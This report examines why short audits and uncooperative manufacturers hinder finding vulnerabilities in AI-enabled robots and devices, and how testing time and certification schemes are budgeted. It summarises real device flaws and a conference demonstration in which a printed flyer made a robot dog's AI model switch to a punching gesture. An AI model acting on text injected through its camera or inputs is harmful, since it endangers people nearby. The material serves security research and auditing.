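# Short audits and uncooperative manufacturers as obstacles to finding vulnerabilities in AI devices

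## AI devices, their testers and the two obstacles

An AI device is a physical product that needs a machine-learning model to function, whether the model runs on the device or in the manufacturer's cloud. The term also includes chips built to run such models. Examples include robot vacuums, robot mowers, four-legged robots and cameras that recognise faces. They are also networked computers, which have security flaws. These flaws can let a stranger see inside a home or drive the machine.

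Two obstacles slow the search for vulnerabilities in AI devices. Testers get too little time with each product, and many manufacturers don't give outside researchers access, answer them or offer them legal protection. How much harm these obstacles do depends on the device's parts, since each one can fail in its own way and needs its own kind of testing.

### The parts of an AI device

One example of an AI device is a robot vacuum that empties itself into a base station. Sensors such as a camera and a laser scanner detect its surroundings, and motors turn its wheels and brushes. Firmware, the software stored on the device, runs this hardware. A radio link, usually Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, connects the robot to its base station and the home network. The owner controls the robot with a phone app, which often connects to it through the manufacturer's cloud service. New firmware arrives through an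 update channel. An AI model turns camera images into decisions, such as steering around a cable.

An intruder can use the sensors to watch and map a home. The physical harm that a flaw elsewhere can do depends largely on the motors. A hijacked mower can do more harm than a hijacked vacuum that bumps into furniture, because the mower has blades. According to a May 2026 Malwarebytes item listed by the search service Vulners, the researcher Andreas Makris found that he could remotely hijack thousands of Yarbo yard robots. Machines that grip things can also be tricked into dropping or crushing them, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *PhantomTac Attack Tricks Robots Into Dropping or Crushing Objects*.

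Whoever controls a device's firmware controls nearly everything else on it. Firmware flaws can be quite basic. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a study of three consumer robots, describes a Hookii robot mower with a service that gave complete control, without a password, to anyone who could connect to it. The mower also had an outdated software component with a flaw catalogued in 2021.

A weakness in either the radio link or the update channel can open the other to attack. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that Ecovacs vacuums and their base stations communicated over a Wi-Fi network with a predictable key. The base stations also did not check that firmware updates were genuine, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-30199* (2025). An attacker within radio range could therefore join the network and send the base station malicious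 software disguised as an update.

Bluetooth flaws also require the attacker to be nearby, but not to touch the device. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) described two separate ways to take full control of a humanoid robot, one of which began over Bluetooth. Attackers can also get in through the phone app. Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) describes how a researcher ran his own code on the Go2, a robot dog from the same Chinese manufacturer, by tampering with data that the app kept on the phone.

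Cloud flaws affect the most devices, because one service commands every unit sold. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a researcher who goes by tokay0 could use credentials from one Shark vacuum to send commands to others in the same cloud region. He took over only a second vacuum that he had bought himself, but in 24 hours of watching one region he saw replies of the kind associated with the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) relays an investigation by The Verge into a comparable problem with the household robot Eiliko. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations across what seemed to be the whole active fleet. Manufacturers can, however, repair cloud flaws centrally. SharkNinja fixed its service in July 2026, and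 owners had nothing to install.

AI devices contain a model, which ordinary computers lack, and an attacker may be able to mislead it without breaking into anything. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026) describes a demonstration at a Taiwanese security conference that year by researchers from VicOne, a firm that sells robot security. They showed a robot dog whose model responded to a picture of a smiling woman with a heart gesture. When they laid a flyer with printed words about combat over the picture, the dog's camera picked up the text, the model ran again, and the dog raised its fists to punch. The staged demonstration shows that the attack is possible but gives little indication of how often it would work on products on sale.

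### Names and scores for flaws

Security researchers call such a flaw a vulnerability. *Predicting Known Vulnerabilities from Attack Descriptions Using Sentence Transformers* (2026) uses the US National Vulnerability Database's definition, which is a flaw in software or hardware logic that can compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability if exploited. With the vacuum, a stranger might see the camera feed or change the firmware, or the robot might not start.

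A known vulnerability usually receives a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number that lets the manufacturer, researchers and government agencies be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The US database holds around 300,000 of them, according to *Automated Detection of Configuration-Specific Security Vulnerabilities via Patch Analysis* (2026). According to the CVE list's own description, quoted in the forum post *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, the list supplies only a number, a status and a brief description, and leaves risk and fixes to other databases.

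The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. In October 2026, a flaw in the Unitree Go2 that let attackers run their own system commands scored 9.4, or "critical", in OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026). According to the same entry, nobody is known to have exploited it. The base score measures how bad an attack would be and how easily it would work, but not whether anyone will try.

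The scores are also less exact than their decimals suggest. *CVE-2025-30199* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, gives the Ecovacs update flaw 7.2 under version 3 of the scoring system and 7.5 under version 4. For the predictable Wi-Fi key, CISA calculated 6.3 under version 3.1, while heise's *Ecovacs Deebot* reports 5.3 under version 4. In *Cybersecurity AI*, the researchers scored their own 38 findings, rating 16 critical and 14 high.

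Robots raise a further difficulty because CVSS was developed around data, and a robot can injure someone. Alias Robotics, a robot security company, has proposed a Robot Vulnerability Scoring System that takes safety into account. The choice of method could change a flaw's score considerably. The thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) gives two severity scores for each of a set of robot flaws, and one flaw in Universal Robots' industrial arms has scores of 6.8 and 10.

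### How many flaws an attacker can reach from a distance

CVSS also classifies how close an attacker has to be. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27509*, an attacker exploiting one of the Go2 flaws that Laflamme reported needs no login but must be on an "adjacent network", meaning the same local network as the robot.

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a free public database of known security flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they rely on on 2 December 2026. Its first analysis used data up to 16 November. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could reach the flaw over a network or from nearby in 897 of 1,134 assessed records (79.1%), and only 8 required someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 fit neither description.

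The evidence for robots alone is thinner, because only 255 of the records are specific to them. Attackers could exploit 167 of these 255 flaws (65.5%) over a network with no login and no action by the user. The share they could reach without touching the robot must be at least as high, because that is a looser test.

The database covers only flaws that somebody looked for and published, and researchers may well prefer remote attacks because they are more serious and attract more notice. The compilers also have a commercial link to VicOne, which helped build the database. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* describes the community as "vendor-neutral", but the community's own profile, CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity*, credits VicOne's laboratory with organising its hacking village. Neither point makes the count wrong, and the general pattern agrees with Computer Weekly's *Why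 embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026), which expects attackers to go after credentials, cloud services and update channels.

Testers often need a physical device to find a remote flaw, even when an attacker could later exploit the flaw without one. The Shark researcher had to extract credentials from a vacuum he owned before he could show that they worked on another one.

### Who looks for flaws

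The manufacturer is in the best position to find vulnerabilities in an AI device because it has the source code, the design documents and as many units as it likes, and can test before the first sale. It may also hire a laboratory, which works under a contract, usually with a budget set in person-days (one person-day is one tester working for one day). The contract also determines how much the laboratory sees. In white-box testing, the laboratory has the manufacturer's source code, documents and internal access, while in black-box testing it has none of these.

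Independent researchers mostly start with the product as sold. Laflamme and a fellow researcher, Ruikai, bought their robot dog and a $400 controller with their own money. Ecovacs' *Security Advisory* (2025) thanks three outsiders, Dennis Giese, Braelynn Luedtke and Chris Anderson, for the information about the base-station flaws. Attackers look for the same flaws with much the same tools, but they set their own schedules and have no reason to tell the manufacturer what they find.

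### The audit, disclosure and exposure windows

The time it takes to deal with a flaw may mean any of three periods. The audit window is the time testers have to look for flaws. The disclosure window runs from the private report to the manufacturer until publication. The exposure window is the time users are at risk, from the sale of a flawed device until someone fixes it. The periods are easy to confuse because they overlap, but changing one may not help with another. If researchers agree to publish two months later, the manufacturer has longer to write a fix, but the testers gain no testing time and users may spend two more months at risk.

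Laflamme's dates for the Unitree Go2 allow all three to go on one timeline.

| Date | Event | Audit window | Disclosure window | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Unitree sells the first Go2 with the flawed firmware | Not begun | Not begun | Opens |
| 24 October 2025 | The robot reaches the researchers | Opens | Not begun | Running |
| 26 October 2025 | They find the first flaw | Running | Not begun | Running |
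| 30 October 2025 | They send Unitree the details and find a second flaw | Near its end | Opens | Running |
| 24 February 2026 | Unitree sends out patched firmware | Over | Running | Closes for most users |
| 27 February 2026 | Laflamme publishes | Over | Closes | Likely still open for the first flaw in the education edition |

The two testers had seven days for the audit, or at most fourteen person-days. The disclosure window for the first flaw lasted 120 days. It is not known when owners first became exposed, but they were exposed for longer than the 117 days between the discovery of the second flaw and the patch. Some owners may remain exposed indefinitely, because Unitree indicated that it would probably not fix the first flaw in the education edition, whose purpose requires that kind of openness.

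In this case the patch came before publication, but flaws can also become public first. Ecovacs published its first notice about the base stations on 8 May 2025, and according to heise the firmware updates followed in July. For some weeks, the flaws were public and owners had no fix to install. The official CVE record for the update flaw appeared only on 5 September, nearly six months after its number was reserved in March.

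### How the two obstacles work

Time limits how deep a test can go. A tester with a few days will try the likely places first, such as open services and missing passwords, and may never reach flaws that appear only when several parts interact. At a DEF CON contest in August 2026, sixteen teams attacked a set of robot security challenges, and the only core challenge that no team solved was an advanced one that combined cryptography with firmware vulnerabilities (VicOne, 2026). This is weak evidence that time was the limit, since the challenge may have been too hard at any length. The Go2 work better shows what a short audit leaves undone. After a week, the researchers could confirm which of several firmware versions were vulnerable, but they could list six older versions and Unitree's other products only as possibly affected, partly because they did not have access to every version and model.

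An uncooperative manufacturer also reduces the time testers have to find flaws. Without documents or internal access, they must first get into the device and work out how it communicates. Laflamme and Ruikai avoided much of this work because hobbyists had already published tools for opening up Unitree robots. The two days they took from delivery to the first flaw are therefore a poor guide to how long a team would need with an unfamiliar product and an unresponsive manufacturer.

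Cooperation can also change what testers find. Unitree answered within a day and asked the pair to try their attack on newer firmware. The attack no longer worked, but that same day they found another that did. If Unitree hadn't replied, they might have published a flaw in an old version and missed the one in the current version.

A vulnerability found in an audit gets fixed only if the manufacturer acts on it, and some robot makers have openly declined to. *Robot vulnerabilities, contributing publicly, getting acknowledged and raising the awareness*, a forum post, quotes three unnamed manufacturers from around the time of a 2018 robotics conference. One left known vulnerabilities to the end user, another did not care about security, and the third told the researchers "We don't have flaws". These anecdotes are eight years old and come from people who were promoting their own reporting programme.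 The robot maker Unitree now has a public channel for reports, and Laflamme found its security team prompt and respectful.

The new database suggests that many vulnerabilities still go unfixed after they are found. Only 127 of the 255 robot records (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Uncooperative manufacturers are one plausible reason for the gap. But some robots may have been fixed without confirmation, and firmware on a customer's robot is harder to replace than software on a server.

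A willing manufacturer also needs enough staff. Laflamme praised Unitree's security team but thought it was badly overstretched. Far larger companies have the same problem. A ProPublica investigation on Techdirt's *vulnerabilities* page (2026) describes Microsoft engineers in a "mad dash" in May 2026. In April, an AI model from Anthropic had found 90 critical bugs in a single product, and findings kept coming in faster than Microsoft could patch.

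## Estimating how much testing time a device needs

Nobody knows beforehand how many vulnerabilities a device has, so a manufacturer can't calculate exactly how many person-days of testing to buy. But the rate at which testers find new vulnerabilities usually falls in a fairly regular way as a test goes on. This pattern helps a manufacturer estimate what more days would add, and decide whether to spend money on more time, better tools or different testers.

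### Why findings slow down

Because testers try the likely places first, the flaws left over are harder to find. A short formula describes this. Suppose testers find flaw i at an average rate of rᵢ per person-day, and the rate never changes. The chance that they still haven't found it after T person-days is exp(−rᵢT). The expected number of flaws they find in T person-days is then a sum over all the flaws:

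N(T) = Σ [1 − exp(−rᵢT)]

A hypothetical device has 30 flaws. Ten are easy to find, each with a discovery rate of 0.3 per day, so a tester needs 3.3 days on average to find any particular one. Ten are moderate (0.03 per day, or 33 days) and ten are deep (0.003 per day, or 333 days).

| Person-days | Easy flaws found | Moderate flaws found | Deep flaws found | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
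| 10 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 12.4 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 35 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 2.4 | 21.7 |

Testers find 12.4 flaws in the first ten person-days but only 3.6 more in the next 15. By day 25 or 35, when some fixed-time laboratory evaluations stop, they have found nearly all the easy flaws but almost none of the deep ones. After 90 days they still miss about 7.6 of the ten deepest flaws. They would need 231 person-days for an even chance of finding any given one of those ten.

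Real software shows a similar slowdown. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers 878 open-source projects that use a free Google testing service. The service relies on fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. The first session found a bug in almost 36% of the projects, and the second in 20%. By the 26th session the share was below 5%, and it then stayed around 2% for thousands of sessions. Developers kept changing the code and adding new bugs, so the later finds weren't all deep flaws that earlier sessions had missed. A device whose firmware never changed might show a steeper decline.

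Not every tester finds fewer flaws as testing goes on, though. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI models look for flaws in twelve parts of Windows without the source code. xAI's Grok 4.7 found 18 flaws in the first third of its budget, 6 in the second and 1 in the last, although it kept submitting reports. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 51, 22 and 43 in the same thirds of its budget. A tester that finds few flaws for a while may therefore have run out of ideas, or may just not have had its next productive one yet.

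### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that rates are constant, which is rarely true. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that when a fuzzer learns from its earlier inputs, its chance of finding a particular error rises during the test. Human testers learn too. They may find nothing for days while they work out how to get the firmware off a robot, and then find several flaws in an afternoon.

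The rate at which testers find flaws also depends on their tools and access. GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws when Kim and colleagues removed the symbols, which are the names programmers gave to functions and data. It found 67% fewer without the disassembler server, which turns machine code into a more readable form. These percentages are rough because they come from one AI model and one set of runs per restriction. But they suggest that ten person-days of black-box testing can uncover far fewer flaws than ten person-days of white-box testing.

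The formula also counts all flaws equally, even though one deep flaw in a cloud service could expose every unit sold. Some flaws have a discovery rate of zero, however long the test, because nobody looks at the part that contains them.

The biggest practical difficulty is that the rates and the number of flaws are unknown. The invented device illustrates the problem, but a manufacturer can't look up the rates for a new robot mower.

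### Deciding when to stop

The Good–Turing rule avoids this difficulty by using only the reports testers have already made. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German naval ciphers, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Good published it in 1953 as a rule about sampling species, and Barakat's *Towards the absence of bugs* applies his passage on it to software testing.

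The chance that the next report describes a new flaw is roughly the number of flaws reported exactly once divided by the total number of reports. Suppose testers have made 40 reports, and 10 flaws have been reported only once. The next report then has about a 25% chance (10/40) of describing a new flaw, which is high enough to continue testing.

The rule follows from comparing two probabilities for each flaw. If flaw i accounts for a share pᵢ of all the reports testers would ever make, the chance that n reports all miss it and the next one describes it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that exactly one of n reports describes it is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. When the second is divided by n, the two differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ, which is close to 1 for a rare flaw. Adding up over all flaws gives the rule.

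In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) showed how the rule could guide a fuzzing test. He ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library and counted the distinct paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had been taken only once, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of taking a new path. After 24 hours the chance was below 1 in a million, and the expected wait for a new path had risen from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes. Böhme suggested stopping there. Six more days of fuzzing raised the estimated share of paths covered from about 98% to 99.7%, and the fuzzer never found a crash.

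*STADS* concerns fuzzers, which make millions of attempts and meet the same path repeatedly. A human team that shares its notes won't report the same flaw twice, so every flaw would come up exactly once and the rule would always give 100%. To use the rule in an audit, the buyer needs two or more testers who work separately, or a bug bounty that keeps its duplicate reports. The buyer also needs a consistent way to decide what counts as the same flaw. Kim and colleagues treated two reports as duplicates if one minimal fix would stop both.

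Many flaws can remain undiscovered even when the rule gives a low result. If testers of the invented device kept reporting every flaw they came across, old or new, only about 1.3% of reports would be new by day 90, yet more than eight of the 30 flaws would still be undiscovered. The rule estimates how soon a similar tester would find something new, and an attacker may have far more time. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that certifiers set a maximum acceptable chance of a new find, but states that the estimate covers only attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's.

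Lee and Böhme (2025) found in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that the rule can also be too pessimistic when discoveries come in bunches. One input that reaches a new region of a program may run a thousand pieces of code for the first time, and the usual method counts each piece separately. Lee and Böhme instead counted the inputs that had reached something new. In tests on eight programs, the usual method would have made testers waste seven times as much time before stopping. The same could happen in a device audit if one break-in reveals a dozen related flaws at once. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) offers an estimator with a smaller bias than Good–Turing on every distribution tested. But in an audit with 40 reports, the small number of reports probably causes more error than the choice of estimator.

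### Why more computing power finds few new flaws

When a test stops finding flaws, an obvious response is to run more of it. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured what this achieves. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. One set of 25 programs contained known vulnerabilities, so they could measure vulnerabilities found as well as crashes and code coverage. They repeated each run between 4 and 20 times, and most runs lasted six hours.

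The researchers simulated extra machines by rescaling the timing of their results, so that an event two hours into a run counted as happening after one hour with twice as many machines. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead, which makes the results optimistic.

Even so, each doubling of computing power added only a roughly constant number of new vulnerabilities. Finding one more flaw in the same time might therefore take twice as many machines, and the next might take twice as many again. Finding the same flaws faster took much less extra computing power. With 512 times the computing power, the fuzzer needed less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that had taken one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes.

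The discovery formula explains both results. In the invented device, each group of flaws is ten times harder to find than the one before. Testing finds about 2.9 flaws in one person-day, 12.4 in ten and 22.1 in 100, so each tenfold increase in effort finds nearly ten more flaws. The pattern depends on this spread of difficulty. Böhme and Falk note that their law fails if all flaws are equally hard to find, or if only one is left. They inferred the spread from the shape of their results and could not observe it directly.

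Attackers also need increasing amounts of testing to find each new bug. In an example from Böhme and Falk, a company runs 100 times its usual number of machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and twice as many machines as the company used that month would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug in a month. This protection disappears if the attacker has a better method, which would raise the rate at which bugs are found.

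In 2026, better methods may have found bugs that extra testing time alone would have missed. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's ability to find vulnerabilities, severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code were reported several times more often that year than before. More people may also have been looking, so better methods may not explain the whole increase. But the old bugs had survived years of ordinary testing, and more ordinary testing would probably have found few of them.

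### Why new testers find what earlier ones missed

Another way to raise the rates is to bring in different people. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied rewards from 35 public bug bounties on the platform HackerOne, up to February 2016. The number of flaws found grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.1, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds.

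Individual researchers, by contrast, had diminishing success within a single programme. The frequency with which a researcher reached a k-th find fell roughly as k to the power −1.85, and rewards didn't rise fast enough with each find to compensate. Across all programmes combined, the frequency fell much more slowly, with an exponent of −1.05. Researchers therefore had a financial incentive to move on to another programme.

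Maillart and colleagues attribute this to each researcher's particular skills and habits, which reveal some flaws but not others. Once a researcher has found the flaws they are good at finding, more days of testing turn up little. In the formula, each flaw has a different rate for each tester. A flaw that is hard for a phone app specialist to find may be easy for someone who works on radio links.

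The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Maillart and colleagues had no record of how many hours anyone worked, so they couldn't tell researchers who could find nothing more from those who had left. Many did leave, and each new programme launched in a month was associated with a drop of slightly more than one report to each existing programme. Programmes with more flaws or better rewards may also attract more researchers, which would produce the same link between the number of researchers and the number of finds.

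A newer comparison, *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), supports this idea. It collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed over 18 months, then had ten AI models search the original code. The best run found only 20.8% of those bugs. Most of the models' other findings were also real bugs, but not ones the maintainers had fixed. Within the same type of bug, repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Running the same tester again therefore tends to find many of the same bugs. However, maintainers don't fix every bug they know about, so some of the difference may reflect their priorities rather than what they could find.

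Kim and colleagues observed that AI models similarly missed flaws that other models found. In 77 of 110 cases where one model found a previously unknown flaw, another model had already examined the same function and never reported a flaw there.

### How far the results apply to devices

None of these studies tested a physical device. The general pattern of a few flaws being easy to find and many being hard probably carries over, because devices run ordinary software and the formula doesn't depend on what the product is. The specific numbers probably don't carry over, because devices can be much slower to test. For their largest set of programs, Böhme and Falk chose only those that could handle more than 1,000 test inputs a second. A robot that has to restart after each crash, or move an arm to show whether a command worked, may handle only a few a minute. Testers can sometimes copy the firmware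 and run it on a fast computer, but the copy then runs without the device's motors, sensors and radio links.

The Windows study is the closest comparison for firmware, since outsiders usually get firmware as compiled code too. It also suggests that flaws cluster, because three of the twelve Windows components, all of which read disk images, accounted for 75% of the findings. If devices are similar, an average rate for a whole robot vacuum would hide large differences between its app, its base station and its cloud service.

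Adding a tester takes more time and equipment on a device than on a website, because each one may need a unit and several days to open it up. Suppose a manufacturer buys 40 person-days and every tester needs three days to set up. Two testers would have 34 person-days left for finding flaws, while ten testers would have only 10. The HackerOne results therefore don't justify splitting a short device audit among many testers. They better support adding a second small team, particularly if the manufacturer provides ready-to-test equipment.

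Flaws in the device's AI model are also harder to count. If two different flyers each make a robot dog raise its fists, they could be exploiting one flaw or two. A rule that identifies duplicates by the smallest fix works poorly when the only fix is to retrain the model, because retraining might stop both flyers from working, or one, or neither. A Good–Turing estimate for the model would mean little unless the testers first agreed on what counts as a single flaw.

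### What to ask for when buying an audit

An audit report should state the person-days spent on each part of the device, because a total of 25 could include twenty on the phone app and none on the update channel. In the invented example, days 21 to 25 find only about 0.9 more flaws, while the first five days on another, untested part with the same mix of 30 flaws would find about 9.3. This favours looking at every part briefly before examining any in depth, and *The Industrial Age of Hacking* provides evidence that such a breadth-first approach makes human bug-finding teams more effective. The date of each finding also helps the buyer see whether discoveries in that part had slowed by the time the testers stopped.

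The buyer should also get a list of the parts that nobody tested, with the reasons. The list could include a cloud service that the contract excluded, or an encrypted chip that the testers couldn't read. Without this list, the buyer can't tell an untested part from a tested part with no findings. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) note in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. The parts that the testers did examine may still have flaws. In the Windows study, one AI model looked at 113 of the 154 functions that contained known findings and reported flaws in only 13.

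Finally, the contract should include a retest after the manufacturer has fixed the flaws. A fix may fail or leave another way in, as the Go2 researchers found when newer firmware stopped their first attack but not their second. New firmware can also add flaws. *Raise or Check?* (2026) used data from 15 software projects to simulate extra fuzzing on days when code changes looked risky, and found that this cost less per vulnerability than schedules that ignored the risk. A major firmware update is therefore a sensible time to buy more testing days for a device. The original testers can check the fixes fastest because they already know the device, but at least some of the remaining time should go to someone who hasn't tested it before.

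## Choosing a fixed-time laboratory evaluation or open-ended testing

A manufacturer that buys a fixed-time evaluation agrees with a laboratory on a number of person-days, and the laboratory stops when they run out, whatever it has found. The evaluation usually leads to a certificate or a refusal. In open-ended testing, the testers continue for as long as the manufacturer thinks new findings are worth the money, and they normally finish by giving it a private list of flaws.

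### How a fixed-time evaluation runs

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, started the first of these schemes, Certification de sécurité de premier niveau (CSPN, or first-level security certification), as an experiment in 2008. *Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products* (2022), published jointly by ANSSI and the German agency BSI, describes three parties: an applicant, often the manufacturer, who commissions the work; an approved laboratory, which does the testing; and the agency, which reviews the results and decides whether to issue a certificate.

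The evaluation starts from a security target, a document of about ten pages in which the applicant states what the product protects, against whom and how. The maker of a robot mower might claim that nobody on the home network can start the blades without the owner's password. Applicants could make the test easy by claiming very little, but ANSSI refuses targets it considers misleading. ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023) gives the example of an industrial controller submitted with all its industrial protocols switched off.

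ANSSI's *Critères pour l'évaluation en vue d'une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024) divides the laboratory's work into five phases, some of which can overlap:

1. The testers check the security target and the description of the product's cryptography, and look for contradictions between them.
2. They install the product by following its manual and check that this leaves it in a secure state.
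3. They review the documentation and, if the developers are willing, interview them.
4. They write a test plan and check that each security function does what the applicant claimed.
5. They look for vulnerabilities and try to break in, which is known as penetration testing.

The last phase includes a vulnerability analysis. The testers list known flaws in the product, its components and similar products, and work out what an attacker could reach. They try the easiest attacks first and change their plan as they learn more. They may fail a product simply because it has too many known flaws to analyse in the time available, so a manufacturer has good reason to replace outdated components, like the one in the Hookii mower, before the test begins.

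The laboratory then sends its report to ANSSI, which may ask for more work before it gives a verdict. Until then, the applicant can't update the product, see results that ANSSI hasn't validated, or contact the testers unless they ask. These rules keep the evaluation on schedule, but they also rule out the kind of exchange with the manufacturer that led the Go2 researchers to their second flaw.

### What 25 days means in four countries

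Germany's Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung (BSZ), the Netherlands' Baseline Security Product Assessment (BSPA) and Spain's LINCE are similar schemes. Ruiz, the technical director of a Spanish laboratory, lists the same basic allowance of 25 person-days for all four in the undated *Analysis and comparison of lightweight evaluation methodologies*. The schemes differ in what they add to that allowance and in how much the testers can see.

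| Scheme | Basic person-days | Additional person-days | Calendar time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPN (France) | 25 | 10 for cryptography | 8 weeks | Partly or fully white-box |
| BSZ (Germany) | 25 | 10 for cryptography | No limit | Partly or fully white-box |
| BSPA (Netherlands) | 25 | None | 8 weeks recommended | Black-box |
| LINCE (Spain) | 25 | 5 for each optional module | 8 weeks, plus 2 per module | Black-box unless the applicant adds a module |

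The LINCE modules cover cryptography and source code review. The access column is Ruiz's personal judgement, and some details may have changed since. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *Secura licensed lab for BSPA* confirms that the Dutch scheme allows at most 25 person-days, although Ruiz notes that the parties can adjust this limit in special circumstances.

Eight weeks contain 40 working days, so 25 person-days is less than one full-time tester's work over that period. The French and German agencies can set a different budget for each product, between 15 and 60 person-days. In France, reasons for a larger budget include a difficult installation, many security functions and communication protocols that the manufacturer designed itself. A robot could easily have all three. ANSSI has loosened its limits, raising the basic budget from 20 to 25 person-days in 2011, making it flexible in 2018 and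 setting the current ceiling of 60 in 2023.

Black-box testers may find much less in 25 days than white-box testers, so equal budgets don't guarantee equivalent results. The schemes also give buyers different information. After a positive assessment in the Netherlands, the supervising agency publishes a statement of conformity and advice on how to deploy the product, according to the Dutch intelligence service AIVD's brochure *Baseline Security Product Assessment (BSPA)* (2020).

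EN 17640, a common European method released in October 2022, is meant to reduce these differences. CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies that published it, say in their announcement, *New EN 17640 'Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products'* (2022), that it is compatible with all four schemes. It offers evaluation tasks for basic, substantial and high levels of assurance. ANSSI considers CSPN to meet the requirements for the high level, and BSI's *Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung (BSZ)* describes the German scheme as an implementation of the standard.

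An amended version took effect in Estonia on 15 July 2026, according to the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2026). The amendment adds material on "composition" and leaves the scope unchanged, according to the project description in DIN's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*. In certification, composition generally means evaluating a product that contains separately certified parts. This could matter for robots, which manufacturers assemble from other companies' chips, radio modules and software.

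### How the attacker's time affects the verdict

A product can pass CSPN even if testers find a vulnerability. They score each successful attack on five factors, with higher scores for harder attacks: the time it takes to find and carry out, the attacker's skill, the inside knowledge needed, access to the product, and equipment. The product fails if any attack on something it promised to protect scores 13 or less.

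Suppose a laboratory finds a way to take over a robot vacuum through its network connection. The attack needs an expert (6 points), no inside knowledge (0), easy access to a vacuum (1) and specialised software (2), for a total of 9 points before counting time.

| Time to find and carry out the attack | Points for time | Total | Does the vacuum fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one day | 0 | 9 | Yes |
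| Up to one week | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Up to two weeks | 2 | 11 | Yes |
| Up to one month | 4 | 13 | Yes |
| Up to two months | 7 | 16 | No |

The vacuum would pass if the attack took six weeks, even though the laboratory knew about the flaw. That may be reasonable for a first-level certificate, which covers attackers of limited ability. But if somebody published the method, the next attacker might need only a day and less skill, so the vacuum's score could fall sharply without any change to the product.

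ANSSI adapted this scoring from the evaluation method of Common Criteria, an older international standard for certifying the security of computer products. Common Criteria also counts the time an attack takes, but it handles the laboratory's own time differently. The applicant chooses an assurance level, which determines the laboratory's tasks. Secura's *Common Criteria*, a leaflet from a commercial laboratory, describes levels 1 and 2 as a general look at the product and its documentation. Above level 4, the laboratory reviews source code, visits sites and does in-depth penetration testing.

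Ruiz says the fixed-time schemes were created because Common Criteria evaluations cost too much and took too long for products that need only low assurance. Common Criteria is still in use, although applicants in some countries now have to apply elsewhere. The Dutch scheme stopped taking new applications in February 2025, and TrustCB, which runs it, directs applicants to the EU's version, EUCC.

### What a certified chip proves about a robot

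Some manufacturers advertise that a chip inside their product is certified. PSA Certified (2022) is an evaluation scheme for chips that contain a root of trust, a component the rest of the device relies on for basic security. The root of trust can check firmware when the device starts, store secret keys and prove the device's identity to other systems. Arm, a chip designer that helped write the scheme's rules, counts more than 250 certified products, including chips, software and devices.

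At Level 2, the laboratory spends 25 days on a white-box evaluation of how well the root of trust resists software attacks that could spread across many devices. PSA Certified says those days include reviewing the security target, assessing vulnerabilities, planning and running the tests, and writing the report, but it doesn't give a breakdown. If the paperwork took ten days, testers would find about 14 of the 30 flaws in the invented device, compared with 16 if they spent all 25 days testing.

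Level 3 allows 35 days, including paperwork. The extra time also covers physical attacks, which PSA Certified adds at this level, and more sophisticated attempts to extract secrets from the chip's signals or disturb its operation. The scheme recommends Level 3 chips for products that an attacker can touch, such as smart door locks.

Twenty-five days may be enough to test one component fairly thoroughly against nine security requirements. But the buyer of a finished robot learns nothing from the certificate about the phone app, the cloud service or the AI model, which the laboratory didn't test. In the Shark case, a certified chip might have made it harder to extract credentials from a vacuum, but the cloud service would still have accepted those credentials for other people's vacuums.

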